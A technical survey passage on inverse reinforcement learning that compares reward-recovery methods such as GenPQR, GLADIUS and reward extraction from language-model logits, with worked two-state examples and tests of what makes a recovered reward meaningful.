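| None (log-probabilities) | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Staying earns 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 0 | −2.77 |
| Mean reward is 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Staying earns 0 in L and 2.77 in R | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 |

The second row seems to describe an expert who enjoys going from L to R and hates going back. The third looks like an expert who is rewarded for doing what it usually does, and the fourth like one who wants to be in R. No amount of data from this environment could show which row is correct. The condition has to come from knowledge about the task, and if it is false, the recovered reward is not the expert's reward.

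### Comparing policies without a normalisation

The difference between two policies' values does not depend on the normalisation. Over a whole trajectory, the terms in $c$ cancel except for $c$ in the starting state, so changing the normalisation adds the same amount to every policy's value. Van der Laan and colleagues prove this invariance for any two policies and any bounded reward that explains the behaviour.

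For example, one policy starting in L always stays there, and another moves to R and remains there. Under the log-probabilities, staying has a value of −3.22 and moving has a value of −0.45. The values are 0 and 2.77 under the second row, and −1.39 and 1.39 under the third. The difference is always 2.77, so an analyst who only wants to know which of two policies the expert would prefer, and by how much, can use the log-probabilities as they are.

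A companion paper, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025), extends this by showing that every reward in the family predicts the same new choices if options are removed from a menu and nothing else changes.

The result holds only for the dynamics and discount under which the expert acted. If the same two policies are compared with a discount of 0.9 instead of 0.5, moving is better by 2.77 under the second row, 13.9 under the third and 25 under the fourth. New dynamics can also change the predicted behaviour. Suppose again that the move action breaks and leaves the agent in L. Both actions then have the same consequences, so only their immediate rewards matter. A softmax agent would still choose to move 94 per cent of the time under the second row, 80 per cent under the third and 50 per cent under the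 fourth.

### The algorithm

When the dynamics are unknown, GenPQR estimates the solution of the Bellman equation from recorded transitions $(s_i,a_i,s_i')$:

1. Train a probabilistic classifier on the expert's decisions and take the logarithms of its probabilities, $\hat u(s,a)$.
2. Start with $\hat Q=0$, and let $m(s)=\sum_b\mu(b\mid s)\,\hat Q(s,b)$ be the average of the current $\hat Q$ over the actions that $\mu$ takes in $s$. The target for each transition is the log-probability of the recorded action, minus $g$ in the current state, plus $\gamma$ times $m$ in the next state. Train a regression to predict these targets from the states and actions, and use its predictions as the new $\hat Q$. Repeat this a fixed number of times.
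3. Output the reward $\hat r(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-m(s)+g(s)$, with $m$ computed from the final $\hat Q$.

Step 2 is fitted Q-evaluation, a standard way to estimate the value of a fixed policy from data. With exact regressions and the reward of "stay" fixed at 0, the estimated reward for moving out of L in the example is 1.39 after one round, 2.08 after two and 2.43 after three. Each further round halves the remaining distance to 2.77.

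The policy under evaluation is $\mu$, which the user chose and therefore knows in every state, whereas SCIRL has to evaluate the expert's policy.

GenPQR also reverses the order of steps in CSI. CSI computes the rewards before the regression, so they inherit any arbitrary offsets in the scores. GenPQR first uses regressions to predict long-run values, then computes the reward by subtraction. It also needs log-probabilities, whereas CSI accepts scores on any scale. Applying CSI's calculation to log-probabilities, with the soft value in place of the best score, would return them unchanged, because their soft value is zero in every state.

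### How errors reach the reward

The theorems for SCIRL and CSI limit how far the expert is from optimal under the recovered reward, which even a useless reward can satisfy. Van der Laan and colleagues instead bound the distance between the recovered reward and the true one, provided that the expert follows the softmax model and its reward satisfies the normalisation:

$$\lVert\hat r-r\rVert\ \le\ \sqrt{C_\mu}\left[\lVert\hat Q-Q\rVert+\Big(1+\frac{\gamma\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\Big)\lVert\hat u-\log\pi\rVert\right].$$

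Each norm is a root-mean-square error over the states and actions in the expert's behaviour. The first term in the bracket is the Q-error, the difference between the regression's result and the exact solution for the same classifier. The second is the policy error, the error in the classifier's log-probabilities. The policy error has a larger factor because every later step of the evaluation reuses the same faulty log-probabilities.

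The two coverage coefficients measure how well the recording covers the reference policy. $C_\mu$ is the largest ratio $\mu(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$, so it is large if the normalisation relies on an action that the expert rarely takes. $C$ is $C_\mu$ multiplied by two more ratios. One compares the states that $\mu$ visits in the long run with the recorded states, and the other compares the states one step after the recorded decisions with $\mu$'s long-run states.

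For the 80 per cent expert, with states recorded in their long-run proportions, the policy error is multiplied by a total factor of about 7.2 if staying earns 0 and 6.6 if the mean reward is 0. For an expert who takes its usual action 99 per cent of the time, the factors rise to 110 and 505. Using the expert's own policy as $\mu$ gives the smallest factor, which is 2 in this example. But $g$ must then be the expert's average reward in each state, which cannot be determined from behaviour alone.

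Nearly deterministic experts cause a second problem, because the logarithm magnifies small errors in small probabilities. In the example, the reward for moving out of L is twice the log-odds of the expert's usual action, which is 9.2 if the expert is 99 per cent consistent and 13.8 if it is 99.9 per cent consistent. A hundred recorded decisions could easily contain no exceptions in either case, with probabilities of 37 and 90 per cent respectively. If the expert never deviates, the log-odds are infinite and no finite reward fits. In practice, setting a minimum probability prevents this. Van der Laan and colleagues used 0.01 in their experiments. In the two-state example, that minimum would cap the reward at 9.2, so the cap would determine the result for a very consistent expert.

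Combining data from several experts can help with coverage. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that many agents act in the same environment and that their log-odds are weighted combinations of a few shared patterns. Data from agents who visit a state can then inform estimates for those who never do. The assumption also saves computation, because the regressions run once per pattern instead of once per agent. With 128 agents, the method was up to 13 times faster than running GenPQR separately for each agent.

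Part of that saving comes from skipping the step that turns the combined scores into proper log-probabilities. Tran and colleagues leave it out because it would break the weighted-sum structure. They report that this approximation had little or no effect on accuracy in their experiments, but its effect is large in the two-state example. With staying as the reference action, it gives 1.39 for moving out of L instead of 2.77, and a softmax agent with the resulting rewards would take the expert's usual action only two-thirds of the time.

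### Simulations against DeepPQR

Van der Laan and colleagues tested GenPQR in a simulated environment adapted from the one Geng and colleagues used. Each state consists of five continuous numbers, there are five actions, and the discount is 0.9. One action, the anchor, always has a reward of zero. In the first comparison, both methods used the same AIRL estimate of the expert's policy, so any difference came from the later steps. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions with ten-step trajectories.

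| Trajectories | Anchor transitions | DeepPQR squared error | GenPQR squared error | DeepPQR correlation | GenPQR correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, anchor rare | 311 | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 1,000, anchor rare | 1,559 | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2,500, anchor common | 6,280 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

GenPQR's lead over DeepPQR is largest when DeepPQR has few anchor transitions to learn from, and almost disappears when it has many. Even when the anchor was rare, it made up 16 per cent of decisions. GenPQR also took about 30 per cent less time.

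A second experiment kept the number of recorded trajectories at 2,500 and raised the number of actions from five to 40, which cut the number of anchor transitions from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's squared error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5 because its regressions use transitions from all actions.

The third experiment used a version with 20 actions and added another source of data. One data set contained the expert's states and actions but no rewards, and the other contained states and noisy measurements of the reward but no actions. Neither data set on its own identifies the reward unless the anchor is known to earn zero. With both, one can use the expert's own policy as $\mu$ and its average measured reward as $g$.

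With 100 trajectories of reward measurements, this version was about as accurate as GenPQR with the anchor. With 5,000, its squared error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with the anchor and 2.25 for DeepPQR. This fits the bound, in which the expert's own policy gives the best coverage. But this version also used measurements of the reward, which are usually unavailable in inverse reinforcement learning. Even with the exact probabilities and averages, it had an error of 0.10, which must come from the regressions. They ran for only eight rounds, which at a discount of 0.9 can leave 43 per cent of the initial error in $\hat Q$, although any part of that error shared by all actions in a state cancels out of the reward.

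The choice of classifier and regression mattered at least as much as the choice between GenPQR and DeepPQR. With 1,000 trajectories and a common anchor, replacing AIRL with an ordinary neural classifier reduced GenPQR's squared error from 0.63 to 0.37. Replacing the neural regressions with boosted trees raised it to 1.07, above DeepPQR's 0.79. Using the log-probabilities as the reward without normalisation gave an error of 3.40, even though this reward explains the behaviour equally well.

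All these tests satisfied the assumptions, since the simulated expert followed the softmax model at the right temperature and the anchor's reward was zero. The transitions were nearly deterministic, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well the regressions handle random next states.

### Joint or two-step estimation

GenPQR never revisits its classifier once the regressions begin. Kang and colleagues argue for learning everything at once. Their objective for a single function $Q$ is

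$$\mathbb E\big[-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)\big]+\mathbb E\Big[\mathbf 1\{a=a_0\}\big(g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V_Q(s')\mid s,a]-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\pi_Q$ and $V_Q$ are the softmax policy and soft value that $Q$ implies. The first term is the usual loss of a probabilistic classifier, which fixes the gaps between actions. The second measures how far $Q$ is from satisfying the Bellman equation for the anchor action, which fixes the offsets.

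Random next states bias the squared term when it is computed from single transitions, as they do RCAL's penalty. Here the bias comes from the variance of the next state's discounted value. Kang and colleagues train a second function, $\zeta(s,a)$, to predict the average soft value of the next state, and use it to estimate and subtract this variance. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates between improving $\zeta$ and $Q$, then computes the reward as $Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\zeta(s,a)$.

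The main argument for GLADIUS over the alternatives is stability. Methods that repeatedly fit a regression to their own previous output, such as GenPQR's fitted Q-evaluation, can diverge even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. GLADIUS's gradient steps provably reach the best solution if the class of functions contains the true action values and the networks are wide enough or meet similar conditions. The typical error in the action values then falls in proportion to the inverse square root of the amount of data.

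This is a good objection to fitted Q-evaluation but a weaker one to working in two steps. The bound for GenPQR holds for any method of evaluating the reference policy, including methods that train two functions against each other, as GLADIUS does. When the method is fitted Q-evaluation, the detailed version of the bound has an extra term for how badly the regression can represent its own targets.

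With unlimited data and a flexible enough $Q$, the joint objective has the same solution as the two-step method with the same anchor, because a single function can minimise both terms. In a small problem with a separate value for every state and action, the solutions agree even on finite data if the recording contains every action in every state. Any difference must come from parameters shared across states and actions. When $Q$ is a network of limited size, the Bellman term can correct a classifier that fits the choices badly, but it can also worsen the fit of a good one.

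Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simulated version of Rust's bus problem, with random increases in mileage. They measured the average percentage error of the estimated rewards over the decisions in the expert's data. With 1,000 buses, each observed for 100 periods, the error was 0.52 per cent, compared with 0.71 for Rust's method, which was also given the exact dynamics and the form of the costs. SAmQ, which fits soft values to groups of similar states, had an error of 1.55 per cent. A classifier trained on the first term alone had an error of 72 per cent, which shows how poorly the gaps between actions determine the reward when nothing fixes the offsets. When 100 irrelevant variables were added to the state, the error for GLADIUS was still only about 11 per cent.

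These averages mostly reflect low mileages, where most of the bus data were recorded. With only 50 buses, the data contained no case of a manager keeping an engine at the tenth mileage level, and GLADIUS estimated the cost of doing so as 13.7, when the true value was 10. Rust's method, which uses the fact that costs rise linearly with mileage, estimated 9.7. Predicting behaviour under new conditions may require accurate estimates for these rare cases.

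The two-step approach lets an analyst check the classifier on held-out decisions before using it, and try a new normalisation without retraining it. Chen and colleagues use a similar design for continuous actions, running each stage once on the frozen output of the previous one. Separate stages also make some errors easier to correct. In *Efficient Inference*, van der Laan and colleagues remove most of the bias from an estimate by using a weighted average of the differences between the expert's actions and the classifier's predicted probabilities, together with a similar term for the transitions. This gives valid confidence intervals for single quantities, such as the value of a policy, but not for the whole reward function. The method requires every action to have a probability safely above zero, so it does not help with nearly deterministic experts.

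None of these papers compares GLADIUS with GenPQR or DeepPQR. GLADIUS applies its Bellman term only to anchor transitions, so it might share DeepPQR's weakness when the anchor action is rare. The bus data could not show this because the manager replaced the engine in 43 per cent of decisions and kept it in the rest, so either action would have been a common anchor.

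## Rewards read from next-token classifiers

GenPQR first trains a probabilistic classifier on an expert's decisions. A language model is already such a classifier, trained on a vast amount of human writing. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reading a reward directly from the language model, with no further training.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax of the logits gives the probability of each possible next token. Training raises the probability of the token the author wrote. This is multiclass classification of expert actions, in which the state is the text so far, the label is the next token and the logits are the score function. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same training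 on selected examples, usually prompts with good responses.

Choosing a token appends it to the text, so the next state is known exactly, and the regressions that CSI and GenPQR use to average over random next states are unnecessary. The inverse Bellman step needs only the logits at the next position, which the model computes anyway. Texts also end, so the discount can be 1, with the value after the last token set to zero.

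Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that every function giving next-token scores corresponds to exactly one function giving per-token rewards. As with CSI's scores, a matching reward therefore exists for any model of text, even one with random weights. Computing rewards from scores takes one subtraction per token, while computing scores from rewards requires working backwards from the end of every possible text. The proof starts from the chain rule of probability, by which a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

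### The extracted reward

Let $f(s,a)$ be the logit of token $a$ after text $s$, and let $V(s)$ be the soft value computed from these logits. At a temperature of 1, the reward that Li and colleagues extract for the $h$-th token of a response is

$$\hat r(s_h,a_h)=f(s_h,a_h)-V(s_{h+1})=\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)+V(s_h)-V(s_{h+1}).$$

The endogenous reward, $f(s_h,a_h)-V(s_{h+1})$, solves an offline inverse reinforcement learning problem. The problem is to find the reward that maximises the recorded responses' score relative to $V(s_1)$, the soft value of the prompt. Substituting the endogenous reward and regrouping the values turns this objective into the sum of $f(s_h,a_h)-V(s_h)$, which is the log-probability of the response and the same quantity that next-token training maximises.

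The derivation is correct but, as in CSI, it does not determine the state offsets. *LC-ERD* (2026), which extends the method, claims that the reward is unique because the logits determine the soft values. That premise is correct, but the training text does not determine the logits, so it does not determine a unique reward.

### What a whole response earns

Over a response of $H$ tokens, the soft values cancel except at the start:

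$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\hat r(s_h,a_h)=\log\pi(a_1,\dots,a_H\mid s_1)+V(s_1).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the total rewards of two responses differ only through their log-probabilities under the model. The offsets only move reward between tokens.

This is no longer true with a discount. If the rewards stay as defined above but the sum discounts them, the result is

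$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\gamma^{h-1}\hat r(s_h,a_h)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\gamma^{h-1}\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)+V(s_1)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{h=2}^{H}\gamma^{h-2}V(s_h),$$

and the soft values inside the response now count. For example, suppose a language model learns to write two-word logs of the 80 per cent expert in the two-state example, starting in L. The log "move stay" has a probability of 0.64 and "stay move" has a probability of 0.16. The table uses log-probabilities as logits, except in the second row, where all logits after the word "move" are 4 higher.

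| Log | First word | Second word | Sum | Sum with a discount of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| move stay | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| move stay, offset of 4 | −4.22 | 3.78 | −0.45 | −2.33 |
| stay move | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.83 | −1.72 |

The offset doesn't change the model's probabilities, but with it the discounted sum ranks the less likely log first. Subtracting $\gamma V(s_{h+1})$ instead of $V(s_{h+1})$ in the reward formula would restore the cancellation.

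Li and colleagues discounted the sum in their experiments, on the grounds that early tokens influence later ones. They used a discount of 0.95 in most tests and 0.93, with a minimum weight of 0.03, in one. With discounting, even adding the same constant to every logit in the model changes comparisons between responses of different lengths. At a discount of 0.95, a constant of 10 adds 6.3 to the score of a ten-token response and 0.06 to that of a hundred-token response.

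Whether real offsets carry useful information is an empirical question. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar result for fine-tuned models and explicitly includes an unknown offset $C(s)$. To use $V$ as a measure of how promising a text is, the paper assumes that $C$ usually differs less between two texts than the true value does. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) instead adds a training method that gives this spare degree of freedom a meaning.

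*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) gives some direct evidence that the soft values $V$ are not always arbitrary. When a language model played Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the average of $-V$ over the tokens stating its moves had a correlation of 0.54 with how much outcomes varied across repeated attempts. The correlation was indistinguishable from noise when the average was taken over the reasoning tokens or the full response. These results do not show that the soft values predict how good the outcomes will be.

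### What the error bounds establish

Li and colleagues assume that an expert wrote the text by following the softmax model for a true reward. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the language model's log-probabilities, over all texts and tokens. Their first theorem shows that, at a temperature of 1, the probability of preferring one response to another under the extracted reward differs from that under the true reward by at most $H\varepsilon/2$. For responses of $H = 500$ tokens, this bound is informative only if every log-probability is within 0.004 of the expert's, which is hard to achieve with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

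The second theorem bounds how far a policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's. The shortfall is at most a multiple of $H^2\varepsilon$ for the language model and at most a multiple of $H\varepsilon$ for a policy that maximises the extracted reward. Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning removes the compounding errors that affect imitation.

A smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller loss, and here the difference depends on what one measures. The softmax expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, but the theorem counts only the reward. Let $J$ be the expert's full objective, $\pi_E$ the expert's policy and $\hat\pi$ the language model. Then

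$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)=\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\hat\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_E(a_h\mid s_h)}\Big]\le H\varepsilon ,$$

so the original model already has a linear bound. If reinforcement learning includes the same entropy bonus, it also has nothing to improve, because the language model is optimal for its own extracted reward, just as CSI's classifier is. The theorem's improved policy comes from dropping the bonus. It writes the single most probable response to each prompt.

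In practice, reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for departing from the original model. Tomihari and Sato (2026) show in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* that, with this penalty and the model's own log-probability as the reward, the best policy is proportional to $\pi(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$, where $y$ is a whole response to prompt $x$. Training therefore concentrates probability on the responses that were already most likely, without adding new information. With $\beta=\tfrac13$, the exponent is 4, and the probability of "move stay" in the example rises from 64 to 99 per cent.

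### Choosing the better response

Li and colleagues first tested the reward on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. They extracted the reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared it with three ways of prompting the same model to judge responses, and with reward models trained on human preferences.

| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
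|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Best prompted judge on average | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Best trained model listed | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |

On average, the extracted reward matched a trained reward model without any training, but it was right slightly less than half the time on the hard pairs, where the worse response has the more attractive style. All three prompted judges did better on those pairs. In maths and code, the extracted reward was not far above chance.

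On a second benchmark with varied user preferences, its average accuracy was 59.3 per cent, against 56.9 for the best prompted judge. Both results are also weaker evidence about next-token prediction than they seem, because the model's developers had tuned it on preference data before Li and colleagues extracted the reward.

### Training on the reward

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, using the reward extracted from a frozen copy of the same model. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8 per cent. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 63.0 to 67.4 per cent.

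The discount makes it hard to credit this gain to better judgement of solutions. At 0.95, the 300th token of a solution has a weight of about two ten-millionths, so a final answer that comes that late has almost no effect on the reward. A gain of this size also does not require training. Tomihari and Sato raised the same model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 50.8 to 68.3 per cent just by lowering the sampling temperature, though their test set-up was different.

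This model also improves with rewards that carry no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones. Other model families gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark, since it could complete 54.6 per cent of the problems when given the first 60 per cent of each, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. Another is that training with random rewards makes the model more confident in what it already favours, which *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) compares to minimising entropy.

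Some of the reported gain could also come from the model adapting to the chat template. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the official template, which Li and colleagues used, substantially lowers the untrained model's accuracy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports different outcomes for two checkpoints of another model that received identical responses and identical random rewards. An improvement can therefore depend more on the model being trained than on the reward. Li and colleagues trained only one model and did not compare their reward with a random one.

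### Dense rewards from fine-tuning

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, start from supervised fine-tuning and reach the same equivalence. They use the reward differently, though. Since log-probabilities are never positive, adding them up favours short responses, so they subtract the log-probabilities of a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\text{final}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s).$$

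A token's reward is positive if the second half of fine-tuning made the token more likely. In one example, changing an overtime rate from 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct wage calculation gave the wrong digit a low reward and hardly changed most other tokens' rewards.

They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained each further on the same prompts with this reward. The table shows the percentage of the time GPT-4o preferred the further-trained model's responses to the fine-tuned model's on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. Ties count as half.

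| Model | Difference from checkpoint | With soft values put back | Log-probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.5 | 59.3 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2 | 52.9 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7 | 51.8 | 40.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9 | 56.0 | 48.1 |

Using the log-probability alone as the reward made the models worse than they were after fine-tuning, both here and in seven of eight comparisons on two other sets of prompts. Adding the soft values back lowered every win rate, although they would cancel if training were exact. Results were also best without a discount, whereas Li, Xu and colleagues used one.

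The successful reward differs from the one that the equivalence with fine-tuning provides. It explains the final model's choices only for an agent penalized for departing from the halfway checkpoint, and the choice of checkpoint is a convention. *Beyond Imitation* also proves that an error in the policy causes at most a proportional error in the reward, but the proof requires a strongly convex penalty on rewards. The equivalence with fine-tuning assumes no such penalty, so the guarantee does not apply there.

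*Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) similarly derives its reward from the fine-tuned model and the pretrained one it started from.

### Many authors, and likelihood as quality

The most serious objection is to treating text as an expert's behaviour. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the argument of Li, Xu and colleagues assumes the training data are near-optimal demonstrations. But millions of people with different aims and abilities wrote the text. If nine in ten writers give the same wrong answer to a question and the tenth gives the right one, a perfect model of the text assigns the wrong answer a reward 2.2 higher. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem and warn that a model could amplify its own biases by rewarding itself for them.

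One reply is that a prompt can select which authors to imitate. Li, Xu and colleagues tested this on responses written for four fields. The extracted reward picked the academic response 76.9 per cent of the time with instructions for academic work, but only 32.0 per cent of the time with instructions for literature and art. The reward therefore responds to instructions about style and subject. The results on hard pairs make it less certain that an instruction to be correct works as well.

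Another reply is that more likely responses are often better. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) grants that this isn't guaranteed in advance, but cites the success of earlier methods that trained models on their own outputs. Tomihari and Sato state the condition exactly: raising a model's response probabilities to a higher power improves true quality at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and log-probability.

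On MATH-500, the covariance was evidently positive. Choosing the response with the highest per-token likelihood from four Qwen2.5-Math-7B responses gave 68.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.8 per cent for a typical response. In a model with random weights, sampling from the sharpened distribution also raised the likelihood, but accuracy stayed at zero. The link between likelihood and quality therefore has to come from the training text and has to be checked separately for each kind of task.

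Even training on preferences may not remove the difficulty. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares rewards computed from a model's token probabilities with rewards from an added output layer, using the same data and model. The probability-based rewards relied more on superficial features of the wording and often generalised worse.

Some newer methods score tokens with a model that has information the generating model lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the reward for each token is its log-probability under the same model after it has also read feedback on the attempt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) gives the model a demonstration instead, and assumes that this makes it close to the best policy it could learn next. These rewards can correct the original model because it is not already optimal for them. *Learning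 Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a separate classifier to tell good reasoning from bad, token by token, instead of reading rewards from logits.

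## What makes a recovered reward meaningful

SCIRL, CSI, RCAL and GenPQR all return a reward that explains the expert's choices, and the logits of a language model give one for any text at all. How much such a reward means depends on which of these tests it passes:

- Near-optimality: under the recovered reward, the expert does almost as well as any policy could.
- Uniqueness: the expert's policy is the only optimal one for the recovered reward.
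- Ranking: the recovered reward puts all policies in the same order as the true reward does, as long as the dynamics and the discount stay the same.
- Transfer: after the dynamics change, planning with the recovered reward still gives behaviour that is good by the true reward.
- Magnitude: the sizes of the rewards show how strongly the expert prefers one thing to another.

### Tests that any behaviour can pass

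The theorems for SCIRL and CSI are about near-optimality, measured by the gap between the best achievable value and the expert's. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) use this gap to grade rewards in general. They prove that estimating the whole set of rewards with zero gap takes too much data when there are many states, so they grade candidate rewards one at a time.

A constant reward gets a perfect grade, so SCIRL's expert-only shortcut could return one without any sign of failure. The grade also depends on scale, since multiplying a reward by 0.01 divides its gap by 100 without changing how policies rank.

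Uniqueness rules out constant rewards, but not a reward for copying the expert, such as CSI's 0.5 for the expert's action in each state and −0.5 for any other. Every state has the same two possible rewards, so the expert's policy is the only optimal one, and would be even if its actions had been assigned to states at random.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention both kinds of reward to show how little an exactly optimal expert reveals. In their version, the reward for the expert's action may differ between states. The construction can then fail in the same way as CSI's guessed rewards, because deviating from the expert's action may lead to a state with a higher reward.

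### Ranking the other policies

Suppose the agent in the two-state example starts in L or R with equal probability, and the true reward is the original guess of 0 in L and 1 in R. The expert's policy is then worth 1.5 on average, always staying or always moving is worth 1, and doing the opposite of the expert is worth 0.5.

Suppose a classifier scores the expert's action 1 in both states, and scores the other action 0 in L and −2 in R. Under CSI's exact reward, always staying is worth 0 on average and always moving is worth −2. If we swap the scores of 0 and −2, always staying is worth −2 and always moving is worth 0. Both classifiers predict the expert perfectly, but their rewards each favor one of two policies that are equal under the true reward.

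Skalse and Abate prove that, except in problems with one state and two actions, there are always rewards that have the same optimal actions but rank the remaining policies differently. For rewards defined on states and actions, two rewards rank all policies in the same order only if they differ by potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive constant.

For a softmax expert, every reward that explains the behaviour passes the ranking test, because differences between policies' values do not depend on the normalisation.

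Comparing rewards number by number would be misleading, because a reward multiplied by 0.01 and the same reward multiplied by −0.01 are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore remove the effect of shaping and rescale both rewards to the same length before measuring the distance between them. The distance is 0 if the rankings agree and 1 if they are exactly opposite. This distance gives upper and lower limits on the most an agent could lose by following one reward instead of the other.

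### Swapping the two actions

The transfer test swaps the effects of "stay" and "move", so that "stay" takes the agent to the other state and "move" leaves it where it is. The test compares an action-based reward, which gives 0.5 for the action the expert took before the swap and −0.5 for the other, with SCIRL's state-only reward, which gives −1 in L and 1 in R. The action values below are the optimal ones after the swap.

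| State and action | Next state | Action-based reward | Action value | State-only reward | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, stay | R | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| L, move | L | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| R, stay | L | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R, move | R | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With the action-based reward, an agent in L keeps choosing "move" and never leaves, and an agent in R chooses "stay", which takes it to L. With the state-only reward, the agent goes to R from either state and remains there. If the expert wanted to be in R, the action-based agent has found the worst policy. The two rewards differ only by shaping, so they ranked all policies identically before the swap, but after it their rankings are exactly opposite.

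The four action-based rewards are ambiguous. In the original environment, the two actions that lead to R get 0.5 and the two that lead to L get −0.5, so the reward could be for copying the expert or for arriving in R. If it is for arriving in R, then after the swap "stay" in L gets 0.5 because it now leads to R, and the agent correctly goes there. A table of rewards over states and actions does not show which one the expert intended.

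A reward that may also depend on the next state can record it, but then the demonstrations don't constrain the rewards in the swapped environment. Every transition there had probability zero before, so any rewards for those transitions fit the expert's behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that for any true reward and any change in the dynamics, even a tiny one in a single state, some rewards that explain the expert equally well are as far apart as two rewards can be under the new dynamics. Their proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state, so it does not apply directly to methods that recover $r(s,a)$. In the two-state example, though, shaping alone reversed the ranking.

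Changing the discount causes a similar problem. Suppose we add an offset of 10 to the original guess's scores in L. The rewards become 5 for staying in L, 10 for moving out of L, 1 for staying in R and −4 for moving out of R. At the expert's discount of 0.5, the expert's policy is still the only optimal one. At 0.9, it is no longer optimal, because staying in L forever is worth 50, while moving to R and staying there is worth 19. With a larger offset, a smaller change in the discount would have the same effect, which is why Skalse and Abate can prove that no difference in discounts is small enough to be safe.

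### Rewards on states or chosen features

The swap favours the state-only reward only because the example assumes the expert wants to be in R. If the expert cared about the action itself, for instance because a rule required it to press a certain button in L, the action-based agent would still press the right button after the swap, while the state-only agent would press the wrong one. Restricting the reward to states assumes that the expert cares only about where it is, not how it gets there.

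That assumption fails whenever actions reduce the reward, for example by using fuel, taking effort or incurring tolls. Suppose being in R earns 1 per step, but each attempt to move subtracts 0.5. The expert still moves out of L, because moving is worth −0.5 + ½ × 2 = 0.5 and staying is worth 0. If moving out of L succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, trying until it works is worth −0.31, so the expert would stay. An agent with a state-only reward that favours R would keep trying, because its reward doesn't include the penalty for moving.

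SCIRL requires choosing particular features, which is an even stronger assumption. Two states with the same features must then have the same reward, however else they differ. Skalse and Abate cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that omits some of the relevant features can lead to arbitrarily bad results.

With a softmax expert, the data can sometimes refute the state-only assumption. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward exists only if one value $v(s)$ per state accounts for all the differences between actions:

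$$\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a_0\mid s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[p(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a_0)\big]\,v(s'),$$

where $a_0$ is any fixed action. In the two-state example, this means that the log-odds of moving in L must be the exact opposite of the log-odds of moving in R. The expert that takes its usual action 80 per cent of the time passes, with 1.39 and −1.39. An expert that moves out of L 80 per cent of the time but stays in R 90 per cent of the time has log-odds of 1.39 and −2.20, and no state-only reward explains it. A cost of 0.41 for moving would, though so would many other action-dependent rewards.

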